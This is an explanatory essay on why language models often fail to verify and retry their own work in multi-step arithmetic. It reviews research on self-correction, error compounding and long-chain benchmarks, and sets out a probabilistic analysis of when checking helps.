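# Why language models often fail to check and retry their own work unprompted, as in multi-step arithmetic

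## What the gap is and how it might be explained

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. Such models can carry out long calculations in writing. They also often get one step wrong and carry the mistake through to the answer, sometimes even when the same model would reject the same step in another setting. Take a chain of five quantities: a = 7, b = a + 5, c = 3b, d = c − 8, e = 2d. A model asked for e might write:

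```
a = 7
b = 7 + 5 = 12
c = 3 × 12 = 34
d = 34 − 8 = 26
e = 2 × 26 = 52
```

Only the line for c contains a mistake, since 3 × 12 is 36. The two lines below it are faultless arithmetic on a wrong number, and the answer comes out as 52 instead of 56. With a check and a second attempt, the chain might run like this:

```
a = 7
b = 7 + 5 = 12
c = 3 × 12 = 34
Check: 34 ÷ 3 is not 12. Again: 3 × 12 = 36, so c = 36
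d = 36 − 8 = 28
e = 2 × 28 = 56
```

The extra line is short and requires only skills that the rest of the chain already uses. Why do models so often leave it out?

### How a model writes

The pieces of text are called tokens, and each can be a short word, part of a longer one, or a few digits. At each step the network takes in all the text so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A surrounding program picks one token, adds it to the end, and runs the network again on the longer text. The loop never removes a token. Once "34" has been written, it is part of the input for everything that follows, and the model can correct it only by writing more text that overrules it. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) give this as the reason self-correction matters for such models.

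The model usually picks what to write next by a weighted random draw, known as sampling. Suppose the correct answer is 36, and the network gives "36" a probability of 0.9 and "34" a probability of 0.04. Sampling will occasionally produce 34, and a second draw would very probably correct the error. But if the network gives most of its probability to 34, a second attempt will usually repeat the error. Both errors look the same in the output, so the text alone doesn't show whether retrying would help.

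The intermediate lines in the example are a chain of thought, the steps that a model writes before its final answer. How much of this a model writes depends on its training. A base model has learned only to predict the next token of ordinary text. Developers turn it into a non-reasoning model by tuning it to follow instructions, without training it to write long reasoning first. A reasoning model has also been trained to write long reasoning, usually through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for correct answers, or on text that another reasoning model wrote. Some models can work either way. Alibaba's Qwen3 models, for example, have a "thinking" mode and a "non-thinking" mode.

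### What counts as checking

Verification here means any step in which a model tests a result it has already written, for example by recomputing it or by applying the inverse operation, as in the division by 3 above. In a retry, the model discards a written step or answer and produces a new one. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) uses "verification" in much the same sense, and uses "backtracking" for abandoning a whole approach as well as a single number.

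Checking and retrying are not always easy to spot. Gandhi and colleagues trained a small model on a number puzzle and at first saw it write remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later in training the remarks disappeared, and the model ran through candidate solutions until one fitted. Text can also sound like a check without being one. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) found phrases such as "wait" in the reasoning for 93% and 97% of answers from the thinking versions of two models that work with images as well as text, but it argues that the models often don't actually look at the image again.

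A check is unprompted if no instruction, inserted word or outside program triggers it. If an experimenter adds "Wait" after a wrong line and the model then corrects the line, the correction was prompted, even though nobody told the model what was wrong.

Forward chaining means deriving new facts from known ones, step by step, until the wanted fact is reached. The arithmetic above is one example. A logical example is deriving "Rex is not a reptile" from "Rex is a spaniel", "every spaniel is a dog" and "no dog is a reptile". Both are fragile because each step takes the previous result as given.

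### Detecting, repairing and doing it unasked

The question "Can models correct themselves?" combines three questions: whether a model can detect an error, whether it can repair it, and whether it does either without being asked.

A model that detects more of its errors does not necessarily correct more of them. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave three older non-reasoning models 500 of the harder problems from a set of grade-school word problems, then tested each model on the solutions it had got wrong. GPT-3.5 judged 81.5% of its wrong solutions to be wrong, but when told to verify and correct them, it reached the right answer in only 26.8% of cases. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10.1% of its wrong solutions but corrected 29.1%. Li suggests that a model can correct more errors than it detects because it sometimes solves the problem afresh and reaches the right answer by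 accident, without identifying the mistake.

Li calculated these detection rates on wrong solutions only, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%. Every trial also began with a request to judge or correct, so the rates don't show what the models would have done unasked.

That last question is the one at issue here, and it raises a problem of evidence, because a model's failure to check its work does not show whether it was able to. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, its expression on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to language models and concludes that a single success or failure on a test does not prove whether a model has a capacity.

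To show that a model can correct an error but doesn't use that ability, an experimenter has to test the same model on the same error in two settings. The model must carry on past the error in an ordinary setting and reliably correct it in a more favourable one. It must also leave correct steps alone in the favourable setting, because otherwise its success is only a habit of objecting. The favourable setting must not reveal the correct value or the location of the mistake, and even "there is an error somewhere above" is a large hint. The ordinary setting must leave room for the model to write out a check, which it can't do if it is told to output only a single number.

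Many experiments use planted errors, which the experimenters insert into the text the model must continue or judge. This gives good control because the same mistake can appear in two settings. But the model might never have made that mistake itself, and the mistake may be unusually easy for it to detect. In actual use, the errors that matter are the model's own, and some of them come from a misunderstanding that would also spoil the check.

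*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) comes closest to meeting these demands. Tsui planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Across 14 non-reasoning models, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's own answer. The result was much more modest for errors the models had made themselves. When these were presented as if they came from a user, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. The test can't show whether the models lacked the ability to catch the rest or had it and didn't use it.

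### Where the gap still appears

Reasoning models now check their work unprompted in many settings, so the general claim that language models don't check is out of date. Silver and colleagues had models begin a solution, altered something in it, and let the same models finish. On grade-school problems, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 still reached the right answer 89% of the time. Two large non-reasoning models did so 42% and 43% of the time, and three smaller ones roughly 10%. The gap was therefore a matter of degree in 2025, even for non-reasoning models.

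Researchers still report the gap mainly in non-reasoning models and in reasoning models with reasoning switched off. Tsui found little or no gap in reasoning models, but a large one in Qwen3 models in their non-thinking mode. The style of the surrounding text can also matter. In the experiment by Silver and colleagues, the early reasoning model QwQ recovered in 66% of cases when it continued its own altered text, but in only 24% when another model had written the opening.

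### Six candidate explanations

Several of the following explanations could be true at once. For example, a habit learned from the training data might appear only when the error is in the model's own text.

The simplest explanation, the *ability explanation*, is that models do not check their work because they cannot reliably detect or repair their errors, so checking would achieve little. If models still fail to correct errors when told to check, that supports this explanation. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) had models draft an answer, write questions to test it, answer those separately and then revise. On formation energies, a property of chemical compounds, the error rate was 29.5% with this procedure and 31.3% without it, because the models had no reference value to compare with. In arithmetic a model can usually produce the reference value by recomputing,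 so the result may not carry over. If models reliably corrected the same error in a different setting, that would count against the explanation. Other evidence is mixed. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), models on one test revised their wrong answers about 3 to 21 times as often as their right ones, which suggests they can detect errors, but their accuracy hardly improved.

According to the *data explanation*, models do not check their work because their training text seldom shows an error followed by its correction. People publish finished solutions and discard the drafts that contain their mistakes. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "But" and "However" in several collections of examples used to tune non-reasoning models, and the typical example contained none. More direct support would come from showing that changing the data changes the behaviour. *Negative Self-Distillation*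 (2026) reports a result of this kind. In one small model, training on correct solutions cut the average number of words like "Wait" from 3.6 per answer to 2.2, and training on the model's own unverified solutions cut it to 0.8. If a model saw plenty of corrections in training and still failed to check, that would be evidence against the explanation.

A chat model receives text in labelled turns, some from the user and some its own. The *role explanation* holds that models treat text in their own turn as something to continue and text in the user's turn as something to judge. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Self-Correction Illusion* by taking a wrong claim from a model's own reasoning and presenting it again, word for word, as a user's message, a tool's output or a stored memory. Under the same instruction to audit the reasoning, the models explicitly rejected the claim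 more often than when it appeared in their own turn, by 23 to 93 percentage points in the settings with a significant effect. The explanation would have been weakened if the rates had been equal, or if the models had changed what they said about the error but not their answers. The rates differed, but final answers changed little, because the models often recomputed the right value without mentioning the wrong one.

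According to the *context explanation*, a model trained to predict the next token continues the pattern before it, so earlier mistakes make further mistakes more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to keep a running total over many turns and rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of them was wrong. The larger that share, the less accurate the models were at the same later turn. Reasoning models were an exception. Their accuracy stayed level, so the explanation fails for them. The experiment also measured new errors rather than missing checks. To explain missing checks, one must also assume that unchecked lines form a pattern, which the model continues by writing another unchecked line.

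The *incentive explanation* is that training did not reward checking, or that the model checked too rarely for the rewards to reinforce it. On the first possibility, *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training models only to produce answers barely improved their ability to verify them, and sometimes harmed it, whereas training them to verify worked well. The second possibility arises because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever a model did on the way to a rewarded answer, so it cannot strengthen a check that never occurs. Gandhi and colleagues gave two small base models identical training on their number puzzle. Qwen-2.5-3B, which already checked and backtracked at times, reached about 60% accuracy, while Llama-3.2-3B, which hardly did either, stopped at about 30%. A model that learned to check from rewards alone, without ever having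 checked before, would be evidence against this second possibility.

Unlike the five explanations above, the *cost-benefit explanation* does not treat the missing check as a fault. Checking takes time and text, a false alarm can replace a right number with a wrong one, and a second attempt may repeat the first mistake. If these losses cancel the gain, a model loses nothing by skipping the check. A large share of checks that change nothing would be one sign of this. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026), which deals with reasoning models that check too much, counts a check as a successful repair only if the earlier result was wrong and the check exposed the error and put the right result in its place. "Let me recompute... I still get 70" does not count. On the opposing side, *ReasoningFlow* (2026) looked at places where reasoning models checked a step and explicitly corrected it, and found that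 the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%. Whether a gain like that makes up for all the checks that found nothing depends on how often steps go wrong in the first place and how often a check flags a correct step as wrong.

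## When checking and retrying would help: the calculation

Whether checking would improve a model's accuracy depends on a few probabilities. Suppose first that the model does no checking and has probability p of getting each step right, given the number that step started from, regardless of how the other steps went. One wrong step makes the final answer wrong, so the model gets through a chain of n steps correctly with probability p^n. At p = 0.98, that is 82% for 10 steps and 36% for 50.

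Sinha and colleagues turn the formula round to ask how long a chain a model can manage. Setting p^H = s and taking logarithms gives the length H at which the success rate has dropped to s:

```
H = ln(s) / ln(p)
```

For a 50% chance of success (s = 0.5), the horizon H is about 34 steps at a per-step accuracy of p = 0.98, 69 at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon, so even a mediocre check may be worth having in a long chain.

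The formula assumes that p stays constant, that steps succeed or fail independently, and that the model never corrects an error. Sinha and colleagues offer it only as a guide to intuition, because accuracy per step fell as their chains grew longer. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that p^n fits long repetitive tasks poorly. The formula is still the simplest one to extend with a check.

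### One check, one retry

Suppose the model checks each step once and retries once if the check rejects it. The check catches a wrong step with probability d (for detection) and rejects a right one with probability f (for false alarm). A retry succeeds with probability p, like any other attempt. There are four cases:

| First attempt | Check | Probability | Chance that the step ends up right |
|---|---|---|---|
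| right | accepts | p(1 − f) | 1 |
| right | rejects | pf | p |
| wrong | rejects | (1 − p)d | p |
| wrong | accepts | (1 − p)(1 − d) | 0 |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives the new accuracy per step:

```
p(1 − f) + pf·p + (1 − p)d·p
= p[1 − f(1 − p) + d(1 − p)]
= p[1 + (1 − p)(d − f)]
```

As long as p is neither 0 nor 1, this is larger than p exactly when d is larger than f. A check that rejected steps at random would have d equal to f, so it would only replace some attempts with others that are equally likely to be correct.

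Suppose p = 0.98, d = 0.8 and f = 0.05. These numbers are illustrative and don't describe any actual model. Out of 1,000 steps, 980 are right at first and 20 are wrong. The check rejects 49 of the right steps and 16 of the wrong ones. Retrying loses about one of the 49 and repairs nearly all of the 16, which leaves about 995 right steps. Accuracy per step rises from 0.98 to 0.9947, and the chance of getting 50 steps in a row right rises from about 36% to about 77%. The horizon at even odds grows from 34 steps to 130. Three quarters of the rejections are false alarms, but they do little harm because retrying a right step nearly always gives a right answer again.

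Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) proved in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* that the condition for retrying to help stays the same when a model may retry without limit. Accuracy per step is then the probability that an accepted step is right, p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − d)]. With the numbers above, the success rate over 50 steps is 81%, so the first retry brings most of the benefit.

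False alarms matter more for the number of attempts. Yu and colleagues' formula gives an expected 53 or so attempts for the 50-step chain at f = 0.05, but 101 at f = 0.5. Checking would still raise accuracy at f = 0.5, since d is 0.8, but a model with a limited number of attempts might run out before it finished. They also trained very small networks, of 1 to 16 million parameters, on multiplication and Sudoku. Checking and retrying generally helped, but the smallest multiplication model did much worse when it often rejected correct steps.

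### When a retry repeats the mistake

The assumption that most needs defending is that a retry succeeds with probability p. This is reasonable when an error comes from an unlucky sample, but not when the model rates the wrong answer as most probable. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a "self-consistent error" as a wrong answer that has the same meaning in all 15 fresh samples. A retry is very unlikely to fix such an error. Li suggests that the errors stronger models still make are "deeper" and harder to correct. If so, retries would become less useful as p rises.

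So let r be the chance that a retry repairs a wrong step, and g the chance that it spoils a right one. Checking adds (1 − p)dr to the accuracy per step and takes away pfg. It helps only if

```
(1 − p)·d·r > p·f·g
```

With independent retries, r = p and g = 1 − p, so the condition is again d > f. Otherwise, a check can lower accuracy even if it detects errors better than chance. For example, with p = 0.98 again, consider a weaker check that catches 60% of wrong steps and rejects 30% of right ones. If retries were independent, it would raise success over 50 steps from 36% to 49%. But if the model mostly repeats its mistakes, a retry might repair only 20% of the errors caught while still spoiling 2% of the right steps it redoes. The check would then add 0.0024 to the accuracy per step and subtract 0.0059, reducing success over 50 steps to about 30%.

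Repeated mistakes alone can shrink the gain from retrying but can't turn it into a loss. In the losing example, the retries were also worse than the first attempts. If the retry is a fresh attempt, with no trace of the first one in the text, then "wrong, then right" should occur as often as "right, then wrong", since the two attempts differ only in order. That makes (1 − p)r equal to pg, so the condition is again d > f, provided the check works equally well on easy and hard steps.

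Retries in a chain of thought may well be worse than first attempts, because the model writes them with the rejected line and the rejection in view. Yu and colleagues add that a rejection is itself a sign that the model handles this kind of step badly. They therefore let the chance of producing and accepting a right step shrink with each attempt, to no less than a fraction k of its previous value. Checking and retrying is then certain to help if the false-alarm rate f is below k·d·(1 − p), which is 1.44% for p = 0.98, d = 0.8 and k = 0.9. Checks with more false alarms may still help, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

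The same reasoning applies to whole answers. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) compares the share of wrong answers that a second pass corrects, c, with the share of right answers that it spoils, γ. If the model's initial accuracy is p, the second pass raises accuracy only when c is greater than γ × p/(1 − p). The multiplier p/(1 − p) is 3 at 75% accuracy, 19 at 95% and 49 at 98%. It rises because a more accurate model has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers to spoil.

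In one of Reitich's tests, a small Llama model solved 500 arithmetic problems again after reading another model's worked solutions. It corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. The other model, which was weaker, improved from 35% to 85% after reading the Llama model's solutions. Both models had outside help, so these results don't measure self-checking, but they show how much the effect of a second pass depends on the model's initial accuracy and the quality of the new information.

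*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives the limit that accuracy approaches under repeated revision. If each round corrects 40% of wrong answers and spoils 2% of right ones, accuracy settles where corrections and new errors are equal in number, at 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.02), or about 95%. A model that starts at 90% improves towards that level, and one that starts at 98% declines towards it. Yang and colleagues tested the theory on eight older models, including GPT-4 Turbo, by asking each question again for five rounds. Their predictions from a single round matched the results well. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports a decline of this kind, in which models failed to recognise their own correct answers and spoiled more answers than they corrected.

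### Carry errors in long addition

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models from 2024 and 2025 to add two numbers and write only the answer, with 100 random problems at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Every model became less accurate as the numbers grew, and most already got a noticeable share of problems wrong at 20 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, and its remaining errors came from not using the code or from miscopying the result.

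Misalignments and close carry errors together accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In a misalignment, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted a few places. In a close carry error, it carries a 1 from a column that sums to 9, or fails to carry from one that sums to 10. Claude's errors were mostly close carries, while those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were mostly misalignments.

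To test whether carry errors were independent, Bie and colleagues selected problems, typically about 75 digits long, with exactly 15 close carries. They assumed that a model had the same small chance of making an error at each close carry, and set that chance to match the model's overall error rate. They used this to predict how many carries the model would get right before its first error. The predictions matched the data closely for several models, and best for Gemma 3 27B, though several models made errors less often than predicted at the last carry.

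For carries within one sum, then, the p^n formula is a fair approximation. But the experiment doesn't show that a second attempt at a failed carry would nearly always succeed, because it compares different positions in one answer, while a retry repeats the same position. Since the digits were random, a model that always failed on certain patterns of digits could scatter its errors in much the same way as one that made errors at random. Telling the two apart would require giving the model the same sum many times.

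Some errors seem to recur when a model retries. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which matches the way its tokens group digits in threes. A retry with the same tokens has the same difficulty. In their running-total task, Sinha and colleagues sampled several outputs from Gemma 3 12B at each turn and took the majority answer, but accuracy rose only slightly. As long as a model is usually right, a majority vote should remove most errors that are independent across samples, so the small gain suggests that many of the errors were not independent.

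### Recomputing, inverse operations and remainders

If errors recur, the kind of check matters. A model can check an answer by doing the calculation again and comparing the results. This seldom flags a correct answer, since a model that was right once will probably be right again. But the more often a mistake recurs, the less likely recomputing is to catch it. If a mistake recurs half of the time, recomputing can catch it at most half of the time, and the retry may repeat it too.

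A model can check an answer with the inverse operation. Subtracting one number from a sum should give back the other, and the model is less likely to repeat the same mistake because the subtraction involves borrowing where the addition involved carrying. But the inverse may be harder, and a model that divides less reliably than it multiplies will reject many correct products if it checks them by division.

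Comparing remainders on division by 9 is a test that takes less work. Every power of ten leaves remainder 1, so a number has the same remainder as the sum of its digits. In 3 × 12 = 34, the digits of 12 add up to 3, and 3 × 3 = 9 leaves remainder 0. The digits of 34 add up to 7, so the product must be wrong. A correct result always passes, so false alarms can come only from mistakes in the test itself. If wrong results were spread evenly over the nine remainders, the test would catch eight in nine of them.

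Real errors are not spread evenly. A single close carry error makes one digit too large or too small by 1, which always changes the remainder, so the test catches it. Two such errors in opposite directions cancel out. A clean misalignment multiplies one of the numbers by a power of ten, which leaves its remainder unchanged, so the test always misses it. For example, 452 + 37 is 489, but shifting 37 one place to the left gives 822, and both results leave remainder 3. A rough estimate of the sum would reveal this error. Based on the counts by Bie and colleagues, the remainder test would have worked far better for Claude Opus 4.1 than for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

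*The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports that when a model wrote a wrong digit in a sum of three numbers, its internal state usually still held the correct total for that column, and the error was in the carry. Adding up the same column again would therefore often just confirm a total the model already had right.

### What checking costs

Suppose a step takes ten tokens and a check takes another ten. In the example with p = 0.98, d = 0.8 and f = 0.05, the check rejects 6.5% of steps, so retries add less than one token per step on average, and nearly all the extra tokens come from the checks themselves. A 50-step chain grows from 500 tokens to about 1,030, and its success rate rises from 36% to 77%. The average number of tokens per correct answer barely changes, from about 1,370 without checks to 1,350 with them.

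In a five-step chain, the same checks raise success only from 90% to 97% and nearly double the tokens used per correct answer. Checking also helps less when each step is more reliable. At p = 0.999, checking a 50-step chain raises success from 95% to 99% but uses twice as many tokens. A model could avoid much of this extra token use by checking only the steps it is likely to get wrong, if it could identify them.

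Checks also use up the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in. Sinha and colleagues told models to re-validate the running total at every turn and recalculate it if necessary. Gemma 3 models that wrote out a chain of thought did better in the early turns, but they filled their context window sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed more sharply. Qwen3 models in thinking mode gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors while recalculating.

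The explanation that models skip checks because they aren't worth the extra computation is therefore plausible for short chains of easy steps, and for models whose checks are poor or whose retries repeat their mistakes. If it is right, models should check more as chains get longer and steps get harder. It doesn't explain a model that skips checks as readily in a 50-step chain as in a five-step one, unless its checks or retries are too poor to make checking worthwhile. The explanation also requires some process that taught the model when checking is worthwhile. Training that rewards correct answers and penalises length could do that. Training on finished solutions would teach the model to leave out checks whether or not they were worthwhile.

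## Tests on long chains of simple arithmetic

The calculations above took a model's accuracy per step as given, but performance tests measure it. The most useful tests keep every step easy and give the model the whole procedure, so a wrong answer has to come from a mistake in carrying out the steps rather than from a bad plan or a missing fact.

### A running total

In the running-total task that Sinha and colleagues published in September 2025, the model receives a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn names one word, and the model must add that word's number to its total and reply with the result. If the first three turns name "alarm" (88), "coach" (−31) and "doubt" (−64), the correct replies are 88, 57 and −7.

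The main test covered seven open models from the Qwen3 family and Google's Gemma 3 family, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, answering without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of about 95% per turn would produce that result, but the model started well above 95%, and accuracy fell from turn to turn.

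When the same models only had to look up a number, or only had to add two numbers, their accuracy stayed close to perfect over many turns. When they were given the numbers and only had to keep a running total, their accuracy declined slowly. Looking up numbers and updating the total together was harder than any of these tasks.

The prompt forbade any text outside a pair of answer tags, so the model had to give each total immediately. Qwen3-8B sometimes broke the rule by writing a whole sum, such as "39 + 51 = 90", inside the tags, and the experimenters marked this as an error. The fall in accuracy therefore shows what happens when a model can't check its work in writing, but not that the model would have skipped a check it was free to make.

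The scoring couldn't register corrections either. To measure accuracy at a single turn, Sinha and colleagues checked whether the model had added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong. A model that replaced a wrong total with the right one would be marked wrong for that turn.

### Earlier mistakes cause further mistakes

Accuracy might fall because the text gets longer, or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues varied the share of wrong totals in the record of earlier turns and compared accuracy at turn 100. Even with no mistakes in the record, the smaller models were less accurate than on the first turn, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong totals rose, and since the record was always the same length, the mistakes must have caused the additional loss. Sinha and colleagues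 call this effect self-conditioning, and it is the main experimental support for the context explanation.

Larger models lost less accuracy as the chains grew longer. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, three non-reasoning models with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct. But wrong totals in the record still made them less accurate. The suggested reason is that larger models are better at writing the most likely continuation of a text, the same skill that lets a model learn a task from a few correct examples. Wrong totals in the record act as bad examples, and larger models may follow those more closely too.

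*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) reports a similar pattern for factual claims in Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. An unsupported claim was 1.28 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one in the smallest model, and 2.85 times as likely in the largest. This is partly because a model that knows nothing about a topic gets everything wrong, but the ratio still rose from 1.08 to 1.71 among answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims. The ratio can also rise because the larger model makes fewer errors after a correct claim, so a higher ratio doesn't mean more errors overall.

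Earlier work had already suggested that one error can lead to others. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions, including whether each of 500 prime numbers was prime. The models nearly always began with "yes" or "no" and justified it afterwards. GPT-4, for example, said that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677, although the product is 9685. In a new conversation, the same model correctly answered that 13 is not a factor. Across three kinds of question, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models made these claims to stay consistent with the answer they had already given.

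Unlike the running-total task, this experiment gives the same model the same claim in two settings, so it is better evidence that the model could detect the error. However, "no" was always the right answer to the separate question in the prime-number test, so a general tendency to answer "no" would have raised the recognition rate. The models also had to commit to an answer before working through the problem. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, the error rate on prime numbers fell to 10% or less.

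A wrong number can also persist without causing new mistakes. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, process a ledger one record at a time and number each record. Left alone, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one count in the model's earlier replies by 10, at around step 100. After another 16 to 20 steps, the count was still exactly 10 too high in all 20 runs. When every later message stated the last correct count, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps.

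Each new count was correct given the one before it, as in the opening example, where 3 × 12 = 34 made the following lines wrong. The mistake was easy to see because the count jumped by 11 between two neighbouring lines. However, the model had to reply in a fixed one-line format and carry the previous count forward. Serval's result shows that the error persists in these conditions, but not whether the model would have noticed it if it had been free to comment.

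These experiments show that mistakes multiply or persist, but not that unchecked lines lead to more unchecked lines. Sinha and colleagues saw something closer to the latter while preparing their prompts. They told models to think step by step before giving each total, but removed the written steps from the record of earlier turns. After a few turns, seeing only bare answers in the record led the models to stop writing the steps in which a check would appear, even though the instruction remained. They mention this as a practical difficulty and give no figures, so it is suggestive at most.

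Reasoning models may be subject to a related effect. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that adding extra text to the prompt led two of them to start fewer additional self-checks, and that the checks they did make were less effective. The length of the context mattered, even if the context contained no mistakes.

### Why thinking mode made a difference

Writing out the steps did not remove self-conditioning in Gemma 3 models. Sinha and colleagues gave them a record with a full chain of thought for every turn, and accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the record rose. But the accuracy of Qwen3 models in thinking mode at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier total was wrong.

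Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, so it may weaken the tendency to continue whatever pattern the text contains. The experiment also removed the thinking text of earlier turns, which may have let the model treat each turn as a new problem. Sinha and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found no references to earlier answers. If the models did treat each turn as a new problem, they avoided the influence of past mistakes by ignoring them, without detecting any.

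Hiding the mistakes from a non-reasoning model had a similar benefit. Gemma 3 12B kept its total correct for longer when it could see only the most recent turns. This works for a running total because the model needs only the latest total from earlier turns, but it would fail on a task that depends on an early result. Telling the models to re-validate every total, as described earlier, helped only briefly, if at all.

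Later work shows that reasoning models can still be misled by a wrong solution to the problem they are solving. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models hard problems together with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to verify each solution before producing their own. One task was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Qwen3-32B solved 78% of these puzzles on its own, 43% after seeing one wrong solution and 25% after seeing two. Answers written after seeing a wrong solution were also more similar to it in structure than answers written without it.

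The strongest models were affected far less. On competition mathematics, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost about 6 percentage points at most. The other models' results probably differed from those on the running-total test because a wrong solution to the same puzzle gives a model reasoning to imitate, while an old total is of little use to a model that works out the current turn afresh.

Models can also copy the wrong answer itself. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open models took a multiple-choice science test after wrong answers had appeared in the conversation. More than 75% of the models' wrong answers repeated one of those mistakes, whether it came from the user or from the model's earlier turns. Seeing earlier answers also made the models more confident, even when the answers were wrong. A second attempt is therefore not independent of the first when the model can see the rejected answer,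 although the more favourable calculations above assumed that it was.

### How far models get in a single answer

Sinha and colleagues also named many words at once and looked for the longest list that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six words. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, managed more than 100. Four commercial reasoning models got further:

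| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Errors left in the answer, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | 1 in about 9,800 steps |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 words | 1 in about 1,900 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 words | 1 in about 1,700 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words | 1 in about 540 steps |

The last column is calculated from the horizon formula and reflects only errors that remained in the final sum. A model that made ten errors and fixed them all would score the same as one that made none, so we can't tell from these figures how much of GPT-5's lead came from checking. The figures are also rough, since each commercial model was tested on only 20 to 50 lists. They date from 2025, and newer models have since replaced all four.

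The order of addition doesn't matter, so a network could in principle add many numbers at once. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with products of 2 × 2 matrices (small tables of numbers), where order does matter. No model could reliably multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but the models managed much longer products with it.

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) reports a newer test in which gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, had to compute MD5, a procedure that turns a text into a fixed-length code. This took 196 calls to simple tools, in the right order and with exact results throughout, and the model had to carry four large numbers from one call to the next. Of the 34 runs that produced a code, 21 were correct to the last digit. If calls failed independently, that would imply about 99.75% accuracy per call. Another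 71 runs, some of them abandoned development runs, never produced a code.

When a completed run failed, the tools had worked correctly, but the model had passed one of them a wrong number and the error spread through the later rounds. Most often, the model had put the four numbers in the wrong order. In a harder version, other copies of the same model did the arithmetic instead of the tools. These copies frequently caught their own mistakes. Each result had to be smaller than 2^32, about 4.3 billion, and a copy that subtracted the wrong multiple of that number often noticed by comparing sizes and corrected itself.

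So the same model checked one kind of step unprompted but often missed mistakes in another, perhaps because errors in the first kind were easier to see. A number outside the permitted range is clearly wrong, but four numbers look as plausible in the wrong order as in the right one.

Pai and Xian also found that the model succeeded far less often when they removed its earlier reasoning from its context. Putting the same text into the model's visible replies instead did not help, and those runs usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. The earlier reasoning probably helped the model keep track of its place in the MD5 procedure. The model did not need to do this in the running-total task, where seeing less of the past helped, because each new message contained the next instruction.

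### Wrong first answers and unfinished procedures

Final accuracy reveals little about how a calculation went wrong. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what models had written in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*. Their problems start from two numbers, S1 and S2, and define each further value by a basic operation on earlier ones, such as S3 = S1 + S2 followed by S4 = S3 − S2. The benchmark has 55,000 such problems, each with 5 to 95 steps. They tested fifteen open models, most of them trained for reasoning, and no commercial frontier models. On average, the first answer was right for 63% of the 5-step problems and 20% of the 95-step problems.

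If every step were equally likely to fail and accuracy were 63% after 5 steps, almost no answers would be correct after 95 steps. The average is still 20% because it combines models and operations that differ greatly in reliability. Accuracy on addition and subtraction was about 35 percentage points higher than on multiplication and division, and several of the larger models stayed accurate on long procedures that used only addition or only subtraction. Repeated multiplication produced results spread over more than 190 orders of magnitude, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched to three decimal places. These steps were hard to carry out even though they were simple to state, so part of the drop in accuracy on longer procedures comes from harder arithmetic.

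Besides the effect of length, allowing steps to use values from up to seven steps back, instead of only recent ones, lowered average accuracy by about 24 points in problems that mixed all four operations.

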